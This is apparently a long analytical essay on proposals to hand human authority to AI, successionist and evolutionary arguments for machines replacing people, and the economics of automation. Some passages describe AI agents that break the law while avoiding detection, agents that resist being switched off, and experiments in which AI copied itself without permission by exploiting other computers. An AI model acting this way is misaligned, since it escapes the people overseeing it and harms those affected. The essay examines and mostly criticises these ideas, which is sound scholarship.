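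Not building superintelligence would avoid having to choose its powers. But it would also delay or prevent the cures that supporters hope for, and it would work only if every country and company capable of building it held back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would be hard to enforce for the same reason. Mowshowitz's challenge is strong, but he is comparing existing plans. The lack of a stable alternative in late 2026 doesn't show that none is possible, and it gives people a reason to look for one before they do anything permanent.

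### Ball's "silent consensus"

In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, attacked what he called the "silent consensus" among many people in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. People who believe this may help cause the outcome by not trying to prevent it. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Teslo told *The New York Times* that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves.

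As evidence against inevitability, Ball argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the silent consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. This is a useful warning against treating a forecast as a fact, but Ball is guessing what people would have said rather than comparing their recorded forecasts with the results. Also, in Korinek and Suh's model, a healthy labour market can come before a collapse in wages.

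We can also infer little about a deliberate handover from slow displacement, because a government could transfer its authority to an AI while most people still had jobs, just as a parliament can vote emergency powers to a president in a booming economy. Ball accepted that he might be wrong. He conceded that if companies run entirely by AI begin to beat those run by people, much of what liberalism rests on "may well have to go out the window."

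Ball wants people to use AI to extend their own abilities. In a lecture at Harvard, he complained that the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". His team at OpenAI is meant to work out how a free society should reorganise itself to preserve individual rights and agency. OpenAI published *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay based on the lecture, with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the company's.

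### The dispute over Anthropic

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She also described an old Anthropic slide, revealed in litigation, that called the company's ideal future a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had repeatedly called in public for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

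Amodei answered the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, writing that even if a central authority could decide things more efficiently, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". An Axios spokesperson told Castro that the outlet stood by its reporting.

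He defends himself by distinguishing between handing over government, which he opposes, and automating particular tasks. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) lists his examples, which are driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He said that more automation of such work is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. But he said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to limit job losses and to keep AI from developing more powerful systems on its own.

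Mills's first report collects earlier statements that she treats as evidence of what Amodei believes. The distinction fits some of them better than others.

| What Amodei said | When | Task or government? |
|---|---|---|
| In "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people should turn decisions over to AI | February 2026 | A task, at least in a car or hospital |
| Democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first | February 2026 | A task, but the use of force is central to government |
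| AI systems will lead research projects and give orders to people | November 2024 | Authority over people, but in a workplace |
| In one possible economy, AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people | October 2024 | Close to government |

The last of these is the hardest to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. But he offered it as one possible economy among others and added that the AI's judgements could derive from human values. Mills also reports his view that people will often want "to stay in charge" even where AI would decide better.

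Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from much more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Parekh mentions one such leader, co-founder Tom Brown, who spoke of a coming "handoff" in a 2025 interview. Mowshowitz, who does not support Anthropic's plans, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He traced the slide to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval or reflected Amodei's views.

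Much of the argument comes from confusing what Amodei thinks, what his employees think and what they expect to happen. Mills's main claim was about a view among employees, while Amodei answered for himself, so both accounts could be accurate. Brown may have been predicting a handoff without wanting one. The public record supports Amodei's statement that he opposes handing government to AI, but it can't show what he would do if an AI he trusted seemed able to prevent a war.

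Amodei's distinction is also less secure than it sounds, because governing consists largely of tasks. A welfare ministry might let AI check applications, then decide routine claims, then hear appeals, and finally draft the rules on who qualifies. Each step could save money and reduce errors. By then, the minister would still sign the rules but might have no official left who could explain them or write different ones. In comments that Castro quotes, Harari similarly fears that in five to 20 years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though "there are still clouds and trees and cats". To rule out a handover, a government would need to decide in advance which tasks people must keep and make sure they stay able to do them.

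The rival executives' positions are just as hard to determine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a *New York Times* conference in November that a gradual handover of society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Castro also finds that Altman's stated position resembles Amodei's. The companies all sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, so their products differ less than their public statements do.

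All of them have money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their listing-day price on the day of Amodei's reply. A reputation for wanting to replace human government could frighten customers, investors and lawmakers. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic, so they gain if people believe that Anthropic, unlike them, wants machines to rule. This applies to Ball too, although his essay gives only his own views. Mills writes that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning over decisions because it feeds a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". The writers have smaller interests, since Axios gains readers from a scoop and Teslo, Zhou and Mowshowitz publish subscription newsletters. These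 motives don't make any of the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look at what each company builds and which limits it accepts.

### How many people want this?

Nobody has reliably counted the supporters. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside those laboratories. This is an informed impression based on conversations in San Francisco, where she had recently moved. Because her estimate covers "some version" of the view, it would count both someone who wants an AI to guard elections and someone who wants an AI to arrange the world. Ball told Mills that the view is "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but he meant the silent consensus, which includes people who expect the outcome and hate it. Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher,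 has publicly disavowed the view.

Williams writes that a handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. That is plausible, but the polls in Castro's article don't measure opinion on a handover. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and a USC Annenberg survey found broad support for more oversight of AI. Someone could oppose a data centre because of noise and higher electricity bills without having an opinion about who should make the laws.

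A 2021 survey by IE University in Spain came closer to the question by asking 2,769 people in 11 countries whether they would reduce the number of members of their national parliament and give those seats to an algorithm. In Europe, 51% were in favour, as were 75% of respondents in China, while 60% of Americans were against. Respondents had not yet used modern chatbots, and some may mainly have wanted fewer politicians. The proposal also left the rest of parliament in human hands, so the results are only weak evidence of support for a permanent AI ruler. They do suggest that much of the public might accept a limited handover if promised better government.

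## The claim that evolution favours replacing people

Supporters of a handover want machines to govern for people's benefit, whereas successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for machines to replace people altogether. Many successionists appeal to evolution, arguing that more capable forms of life have often displaced less capable ones and that people should accept that their turn has come.

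This argument combines a prediction that machines will outcompete people, a claim that nothing can stop this, and a judgement that it would be good. Someone can hold one of these views without the others. A doctor may predict that a patient will die within a year, know that nothing can prevent it, and still think the death would be a great loss.

### From Butler's letter to the "bootloader"

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius". Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. In his view, machines that served people well survived and improved, so usefulness shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. He expected machines to surpass people in power and self-control, and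 to keep people as people keep horses and dogs.

Butler thought the machines would be kind, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. This would give people some leverage, but only until machines could reproduce without help. He called machine supremacy a question of time and proposed destroying every machine at once. The letter is partly a joke, with a footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe. But even in this early version of the claim, Butler predicted that superior beings would take over and wanted to fight them.

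The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar prediction and welcomed it. In *Mind Children* (1988) he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected people, like aged parents, to "silently fade away". In *Robot* (1999) he compared people to South America's marsupials, which he said had lost out to northern mammals once a land bridge joined the continents. Later fossil research suggests that South America's large marsupial-like predators had mostly died out before their big northern rivals arrived, so the example is weaker than he thought. Moravec argued that robot industries in a completely free market would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live. He accepted that taxes and laws could protect people for a while, so his prediction depends on what governments do.

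Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), thinks the outcome is inevitable. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in 2025:

1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

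The conclusion is that power will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. But people can agree to stop one particular thing without agreeing on how to run the world. In 1987, countries that disagreed about a great deal agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to limit, because it could offer a military advantage that those chemicals didn't, but the lack of a world government doesn't make every outcome inevitable. The fourth step is also uncertain, because the most intelligent people are seldom the most powerful, though a gap in intelligence as wide as the one between people and gorillas would matter more. Even if all four steps are right, the change could take 20 years or 2,000.

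Sutton also thinks people should be proud of their successors. In his view, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. In the lecture abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) describes AI as perhaps the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it. He doesn't explain why inevitability would be a reason to embrace it. He was more careful with Patel, admitting that succession could turn out well or badly, although NUS News, the National University of Singapore's news site, quotes him as expecting an "unalloyed good".

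The physicist Guillaume Verdon, using the name Beff Jezos, co-founded the online movement effective accelerationism in 2022. Its founders argued from physics that the universe favours civilisations that capture and use more energy, that people should go along with this, and that intelligence need not stay biological. Many people who adopted the label only wanted faster technology and fewer rules. The investor Marc Andreessen, who named Beff Jezos as a patron saint in his 2023 manifesto, insists that technology serves people.

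Using more energy can't be what makes a civilisation good. The Sun gives off more energy in one second than people use in 500,000 years at today's rate, but that doesn't make it better than human civilisation. An accelerationist could answer that only intelligent uses of energy count. The argument would then depend on the value of intelligence, which physics does not establish.

The latest version of the claim compares people to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing left to do. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Lily Davis's essay in Arena, traces how Elon Musk has used the word. In 2014 he hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". In April 2025 he wrote that they increasingly appeared to be. In November 2026, Teslo quoted him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great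 success condition for a biological bootloader". His prediction had hardly changed, but he now seemed to approve of the outcome he had feared.

Davis argues that building superintelligence may be the purpose of human life, much as cracking nuts is the purpose of a finch's curved beak. But finches have curved beaks because earlier finches with curved beaks ate better and left more young. Nobody's ancestors left more children by building superintelligence, so evolution did not make people for that purpose. Davis also suggests that a species' purpose is its greatest contribution to the universe, but by that standard the purpose of the dinosaurs may have been to die out and leave room for mammals.

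Davis anticipates an objection from Nozick, who imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food. They would have a purpose, but few would accept it as the meaning of their lives. She replies that superintelligence is a far grander purpose, and a more personal one because AI learns from almost everything people have written. Her reply makes the purpose more attractive, but doesn't show that it would be good for people to disappear once they had fulfilled it.

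### What selection can and can't tell us

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives the most careful version of the prediction, which he fears will come true. He argues that natural selection will act on AI because three conditions will hold, none of which requires DNA, sex or death. AI systems will differ from each other (variation). New ones will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt what works (inheritance, which he calls retention). Some kinds will spread faster than others (differential success).

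One firm might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. It earns more, so other firms copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

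Suppose there are 99 law-abiding agents and one of the other kind. Law-abiding agents increase by 5% in each period and the others by 10%. After *n* periods, the faster type's share of the total is

1 ÷ (1 + 99 × (1.05 ÷ 1.10)ⁿ).

| Periods | Faster type | Slower type | Faster type's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 50 | 117 | 1,135 | 9% |
| 100 | 13,781 | 13,019 | 51% |
| 150 | 1.6 million | 149,000 | 92% |
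| 200 | 190 million | 1.7 million | 99% |

The faster type passes half of the total in the 99th period. Halfway through that time, it is still a small minority. But the slower type grows too, and after 100 periods it is more than 130 times as numerous as it was at the start. It declines in number only if both types need the same limited land, energy or money. If there were room for only 100 agents in total, the slower type would fall from 99 to 49 after 100 periods and to one after 200. So even if machines come to outnumber or outproduce people, they won't necessarily replace them.

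The calculation also doesn't measure what either type is worth. It only predicts which will become common, and it would be the same if the faster type were antibiotic-resistant bacteria or fraudulent emails.

An experiment with real AI agents illustrates the same point. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of 20 agents doing hard arithmetic for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. New agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using altered copies of the most profitable agents' instructions. Nobody told the agents about the money, so they could not plan around it.

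In one market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94%. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid for each word or part of a word they wrote. Agents that worked through a problem went bankrupt, and the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 10%. In eight of this market's ten runs, all the surviving agents descended from a single original one. The fittest agents survived in both markets, but in the second the fittest were those that wrote little, even though their answers were nearly always wrong.

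Selection may not even be good for the winners. Hendrycks points out that male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which may account for a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, although lions as a whole might be better off with it. Machines that evolved through unrestrained competition could likewise end up in endless conflict with each other. A successionist who wants machine civilisation to flourish therefore has reason to oppose letting evolution shape it.

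### What cells gave up to become bodies

Some writers expect people and machines to merge rather than compete. The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes the internet as the beginning of a "global brain", the nervous system of an organism made up of all people and their machines. He expects this system to be decentralised and to give individuals more freedom.

In a 2025 article, the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg asked whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole (Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025)). Such mergers happened before when genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe formed the complex cell, and single cells formed bodies.

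In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) writes that the parts lost much of their autonomy in every transition. A free-living cell divides when it has enough food. A skin cell divides only when signals from the rest of the body allow it, and usually destroys itself if it is badly damaged. Its descendants die with the body, because only eggs and sperm can start a new body. Cells that go back to multiplying for themselves are a cancer. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but have lost nearly all their genes. Human mitochondria have 37 left, and the cell's nucleus controls most of what they do.

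The partner that starts a merger does not necessarily end up in charge. Rainey warns that people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they created the AI.

For this to happen, selection would have to act on combinations of people and AI that reproduce together. Rainey's simplest example is a rule that every child receives an AI derived from its parents' AIs. This would be slow, since 40 human generations take about a thousand years. Companies could change faster. If a firm stored its routines and knowledge in an AI, it could copy that AI to new branches, which would hire new people and keep those who followed the AI's instructions. Competition would then favour the combinations that copied themselves most reliably.

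Even so, a merged human–AI organism could thrive while its members lived worse than people do now. According to a press release published by the German science news service idw, many of life's great transitions reduced autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms. A body is more complex than a loose group of cells, but people, unlike skin cells, have plans of their own to give up.

Some nevertheless see merging as the safest course. In 2017, Sam Altman wrote that people could either be the "biological bootloader" and fade away or work out how to merge with machines (quoted in The Nation, 2026). Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, recommends merging as a hedge against extinction and irrelevance. But being necessary would not be enough to protect people. They would also need to be able to leave or stop work to get better terms. Mitochondria can do neither, even though most human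 cells would die without them.

### Who does the breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that competition doesn't have to produce selfish AI. Domestic dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, but breeders choose which dogs reproduce and have mostly made them friendlier than wolves. AI companies can similarly choose to copy helpful and obedient systems. Engineers can also foresee some effects of a change, redesign a whole system at once and borrow ideas from rivals, which blind evolution cannot do in the same way.

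If people in the example above held the faster type to 4% growth after the 50th period, its share would fall from 9% to 6% by the 100th instead of passing half. The outcome is therefore not inevitable as long as people control which systems get copied. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), also by Boudry, emphasises this control. He agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI that could reproduce without human supervision would be very dangerous.

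The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They think the ecosystem scenario is closer than Boudry does. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) cites research in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. These were experiments, and the copies might not survive if people tried to delete them. But AI can already copy itself, so a lack of that ability is not what prevents the ecosystem scenario. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should have measurable thresholds for telling when a system has become able to evolve.

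Breeders can also make mistakes while fully in control. People who bred pugs for flat faces unintentionally produced dogs that struggle to breathe. The arithmetic experiment did not reward wrong answers, but it selected for cheap agents, which wrote less and made more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues knew about this link in advance, but a company may not know which faults accompany the traits it wants. Müller and colleagues add that breeders judge complex AI mainly by its behaviour in tests, which can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

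*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that people will decide, at least at first, which AI systems receive computing power and so which kinds multiply. People may also lose that role, because AI is already helping to design its successors. Estep reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its products and systems. He doubts that natural selection in the usual sense is at work, because AI lacks most of what drives it, such as large populations and generations that die. In his account, people protect AI systems from interference, improve them and obtain more resources for them, so AI could gain power without any drive to seek it.

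Even successful breeding may not help most people, because a well-trained guard dog obeys its owner and not the neighbours. Competition could lead firms to select AI that is honest and harmless but also excellent at replacing staff. Boudry and Friederich therefore have a good answer to the fear of selfish machines, but not to the fear that ordinary people will lose their leverage when obedient machines replace them.

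### Huxley's garden

Thomas Henry Huxley was Darwin's best-known defender, but he did not think people could learn how to live from evolution. In his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics", he said that society makes moral progress by combating the struggle for existence rather than imitating it. He pointed out that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. He later compared civilisation to a garden whose gardener keeps alive plants that would lose to weeds outside the wall. The weeds would return if the gardener stopped working, but that would not make them better plants.

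The American philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too. A successionist could say the same about machines, which are as much a product of evolution as the people who build them. That is true, but if everything people do counts as nature, so does refusing to build the machines, and the advice to follow nature rules nothing out.

David Hume identified the underlying mistake in 1739–40, when he noticed that writers on morality moved from describing how things are to saying how they ought to be without explaining the step. The evolutionary argument needs an extra premise to get from "machines will spread" to "this would be good". If that premise is that whatever spreads is good, it is false, because cancers and drug-resistant bacteria also spread.

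Successionists can offer better premises, such as that intelligence or complexity is valuable for its own sake. They can also point out that human values evolved, so people who trust those values already rely on evolution. But admiration for intelligence is one of those values, so doubting them because they evolved would weaken the successionist case as well. Once successionists say openly what they value, they no longer need to appeal to evolution, because if intelligence is good, it would be good even when selection worked against it.

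### Would the successors feel anything?

Machines could run factories, explore space and write symphonies without experiencing any of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a society like this, with great technical achievements and nobody to enjoy them, a "Disneyland without children". If experience is what makes lives go well or badly, replacing people with such machines would be a total loss, however intelligent the machines were.

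Selection offers little reassurance, because customers usually pay for results, as Harari's taxi passenger does, and not for the experience of producing them. The founders of effective accelerationism claimed that unconscious machines would lose out to conscious ones. But chess programs that few people consider conscious already beat every human player.

Successionists can answer that nobody can observe another person's experiences either. People infer them from behaviour, and might one day do the same with machines. But people have similar brains and a common ancestry, which supports the inference. A chatbot's statements about its feelings are weaker evidence than a person's, because it has learned from vast amounts of human writing about feelings. In 2023, 19 researchers assessed AI systems against leading scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidates for consciousness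 among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one.

This uncertainty is a reason to wait, even for people who care about the very long-term future. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe makes about one in five billion reachable galaxies unreachable each year. If we took a century to find out whether machines have experiences, we would therefore lose about one in 50 million. Hendrycks makes a similar argument against rushing. The argument depends on people being able to delay safely for that long, and an accelerationist might fear that a war or an asteroid would destroy civilisation first. But they would have to weigh the chance of such a disaster against the chance of filling the universe with machines that feel nothing.

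### Why prefer people?

The best successionist argument does not depend on evolution. If machines loved, suffered, hoped and reasoned at least as fully as people do, anyone who still thought people mattered more just because they are human would need to justify that preference. It looks like racism, in which people also favour those who resemble them. The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued similarly on behalf of animals, calling the preference speciesism. The Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Musk a speciesist for worrying that machines might replace people.

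Sutton likewise warned Patel against feeling that people are entitled to always have their way because they were here first. At another event, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves (Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*). If machines had rich inner lives, this would be hard to deny, because being made of silicon would no more excuse cruelty towards them than skin colour excuses cruelty towards people.

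But if machines mattered as much as people, that would be a reason for the two to live together rather than for machines to replace people. A family doesn't have to give up its house because an equally deserving family would like to live there.

A successionist could reply that the machines might deserve it more. Perhaps the energy that supports one person could support a thousand digital minds, each happier than any human. If only total happiness mattered, replacing people would then be right. But the same reasoning would justify replacing everyone alive today with happier human beings, which almost nobody would accept. Most people think that those who already exist have claims of their own, beyond the happiness they add to the total. This objection is weaker against a gradual succession in which people have fewer children and nobody is harmed.

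The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people can reasonably want to keep a valuable thing because it is *this* thing, and not exchange it for something slightly better. Parents, for example, do not want to swap their daughter for a cleverer child. On this view, people can object to humanity's replacement without claiming that humanity is the best species possible. Cohen's argument has limits, because the alternative might be far better, and many people have wanted to preserve things that deserved to go, such as aristocracies.

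Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, rejected the demand for a neutral justification. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without people. He thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed with them, "Which side are you on?" He argued that values such as fairness and kindness are human values, and that there is no point of view of the universe from which to overrule them. This challenges Sutton's appeal to that point of view. But racists also ask whose side people are on, so loyalty can't justify everything people do for their own group. It is a much more plausible reason for refusing to disappear than for mistreating others.

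Successionists can also say that machines would be on our side because they are our children. Sutton told Patel that people can choose to see AI as their offspring and celebrate its achievements, or to be horrified by it. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since Nazis were human and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested teaching AI good values such as honesty, as parents teach their children, without trying to control everything it later does. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach.

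The comparison with children also leaves out that parents don't usually have to die or lose their homes for their children to grow up, and that one couple's decision to have a child doesn't end everyone else's family line.

Sutton thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future should go the way one wants. But building a successor to humanity would also force one group's idea of the future on everyone else. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and called this very important. Few versions of succession would meet that condition, since a company could build humanity's replacement without asking anyone outside it.

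## What efficiency arguments leave out

Many people who want machines to do more of the world's work do not want machines to replace humanity. They think machines would make people richer and safer and spare them much drudgery.

Earlier machines made goods cheaper, work safer and chores faster. A pound of fine cotton yarn cost 38 shillings in Britain in 1786 and less than 7 shillings in 1807, mainly because of spinning machines. In 1907, 3,242 people died in American coal mines, out of about 680,000 who worked there. Roughly ten a year die now, and a miner's risk of dying at work has fallen by more than 95%, thanks to machines, safety laws and a shift to surface mining. In an American test in the 1940s, a farmer's wife took about four hours to wash a load of laundry by hand and 41 minutes with electric equipment.

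Poor people often gain the most as consumers. Suppose AI cuts the price of a medical consultation from $50 to $1. A family that earns $100,000 and sees a doctor ten times a year saves $490, about half a percent of its income. For a family that earns $5,000, the same saving is nearly 10% of income, and the family may be able to afford a doctor for the first time. Anyone who wants to protect existing jobs has to explain why the poorer family should go without medical care so that a better-paid person can keep working.

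### Could the winners pay the losers?

Almost every large change hurts someone, so economists need a way to judge changes with both winners and losers. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what is now the standard test. A change counts as efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of tariffs on imported grain, which made bread cheaper but threatened landlords' rents. He thought economists had no special authority to say whether the landlords should get compensation.

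Suppose everyone has an income of $40,000 a year, and a phone company replaces 5,000 workers with AI and lowers its prices. Its 12 million customers each save $10 a year, and the workers find new jobs that pay $20,000 less. The customers gain $120 million and the workers lose $100 million, so the change passes the test. If each customer gave the workers $8.34 a year, that would cover all their lost pay and leave each customer $1.66 better off.

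But $10 makes little difference to a customer, while $20,000 is half a worker's income. One common way to allow for this is to assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that equal percentage changes count equally. The sums are then:

- customers' gain = 12,000,000 × ln(40,010 ÷ 40,000) ≈ 3,000 units
- workers' loss = 5,000 × ln(40,000 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 3,470 units

By this measure, the change does more harm than good unless the customers actually pay. The result depends on who gains and how many people share the loss. In every row of the table, gains exceed losses by $20 million.

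| Version of the example | Welfare gain | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,000 | 3,470 |
| The customers have incomes of $10,000 | 12,000 | 3,470 |
| 10,000 workers lose $10,000 each | 3,000 | 2,880 |

Counting dollars treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. On a logarithmic scale, falling from $40,000 to $20,000 is exactly as bad as rising from $40,000 to $80,000 is good. Using this scale also requires adding one person's welfare to another's. The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that science could do this. Both measures include only income.

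The efficiency case can still hold under the welfare measure. With poor customers, the gain is more than three times the loss. Gains can also last longer than losses. In the original example, if the workers earn less for 20 years but customers save money for 50, the gain is 150,000 units and the loss is about 69,000.

Hicks later argued that if a country consistently followed the test, nearly everyone would probably gain eventually, because people who lost from one change would win from others. This is a good defence when losses fall on different people each time, but it is weaker if AI takes over the same worker's tasks one after another. Restrepo finds that if better software sets the pace of automation, workers' pay drops suddenly when AI learns the last task that uses their skill. Losers have also often obtained compensation because they could strike or vote. If they lose that leverage,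 the winners' ability to compensate them does them little good.

### What happened to the weavers

Britain's handloom weavers gained from automation at first. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, but turning it into cloth still took a person, and a weaver in Bolton could earn 33 shillings a week in 1795. That wage fell to 14 shillings in 1815 and 5 shillings and sixpence around 1830, although the cost of living was roughly the same as in 1795.

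Power looms explain only part of the fall in handloom weavers' wages. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, when wages had already fallen a long way. Plain weaving was easy to learn, and so many people took it up that they drove down one another's pay. Parliament refused to set a minimum wage for them in 1808. Power looms, which numbered about 100,000 by 1833, then ended any chance of recovery. The number of handloom weavers in the cotton trade fell from about 240,000 in the 1820s to some 43,000 in 1850.

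Historians disagree about how other workers fared. Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Charles Feinstein likewise found that working-class living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier calculated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Much of the dispute is about which prices to use.

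Even if wages stagnated, machines may not have been the cause. Britain's population doubled between 1801 and 1851, and it fought a long war against France. Without the new industries, wages might have fallen. In Allen's figures, real wages then rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, faster than output per worker. But a weaver who was 20 in 1795 was 65 by 1840, so the people who gained the most were mostly not those who had lost.

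### Pennsylvania's lost jobs

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) follows individual workers through their quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1986, using a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workforce. It compares 9,568 people who left their firms in the 1980s with 14,028 who stayed, all of whom had been with their firm since at least 1974. The main analysis includes only leavers whose firms had shrunk by more than 30%, to exclude most people who had resigned or performed badly.

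Six years after leaving, these workers still earned 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs. Their pay had begun to fall behind three years before they left. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector lost 38%, compared with about 20% for those who found another manufacturing job. The figures exclude anyone who had no earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole calendar year, which removes people who had retired or moved away, but also people who never found another job.

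Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* found that displaced workers in Connecticut had smaller losses, which were more than 30% of earnings at first but at most 15% after six years. Jacobson and colleagues estimate that even a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced Pennsylvania's long-term losses by only 30%.

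Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania records to death records up to 2006 in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). In the year after losing a long-held job, men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who hadn't lost theirs. Twenty years later, their yearly risk was still 10% to 15% higher. If that continued, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. The effect was small for men who lost their jobs near retirement age.

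To check whether firms had laid off their least healthy workers first, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared whole firms, counting both the workers who stayed and those who left, and got consistent results. They estimate that lower pay could explain 50% to 75% of the long-term rise in deaths, and less steady pay another 20% to 25%. If so, compensation could prevent much of the harm, although the estimate relies on a correlation between pay and death rates. European studies give mixed results. Swedish men had a higher risk of death for up to four years after losing their jobs, but a Finnish study found no increase. Europeans who lose their jobs usually keep their health insurance and often lose less income than Americans do.

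An efficiency argument can include these deaths and still favour the machines. Suppose the driverless vehicles that would save 30,000 lives a year on American roads also put 4 million drivers out of work. If 3 in every 1,000 drivers would normally die in a year and losing their jobs doubled that risk, 12,000 more would die in the first year, and fewer in later years. The vehicles would still prevent more deaths than the job losses caused, and paying the drivers properly could widen the difference.

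### Marienthal and the uses of a job

Earnings and death records miss much of what people lose with a job. From November 1931 to May 1932, a team led by Paul Lazarsfeld studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. Unemployment affected about three-quarters of its families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. The researchers kept records on 478 families. They also collected 62 life histories, detailed time sheets from 80 people and records of what 40 families ate, according to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020).

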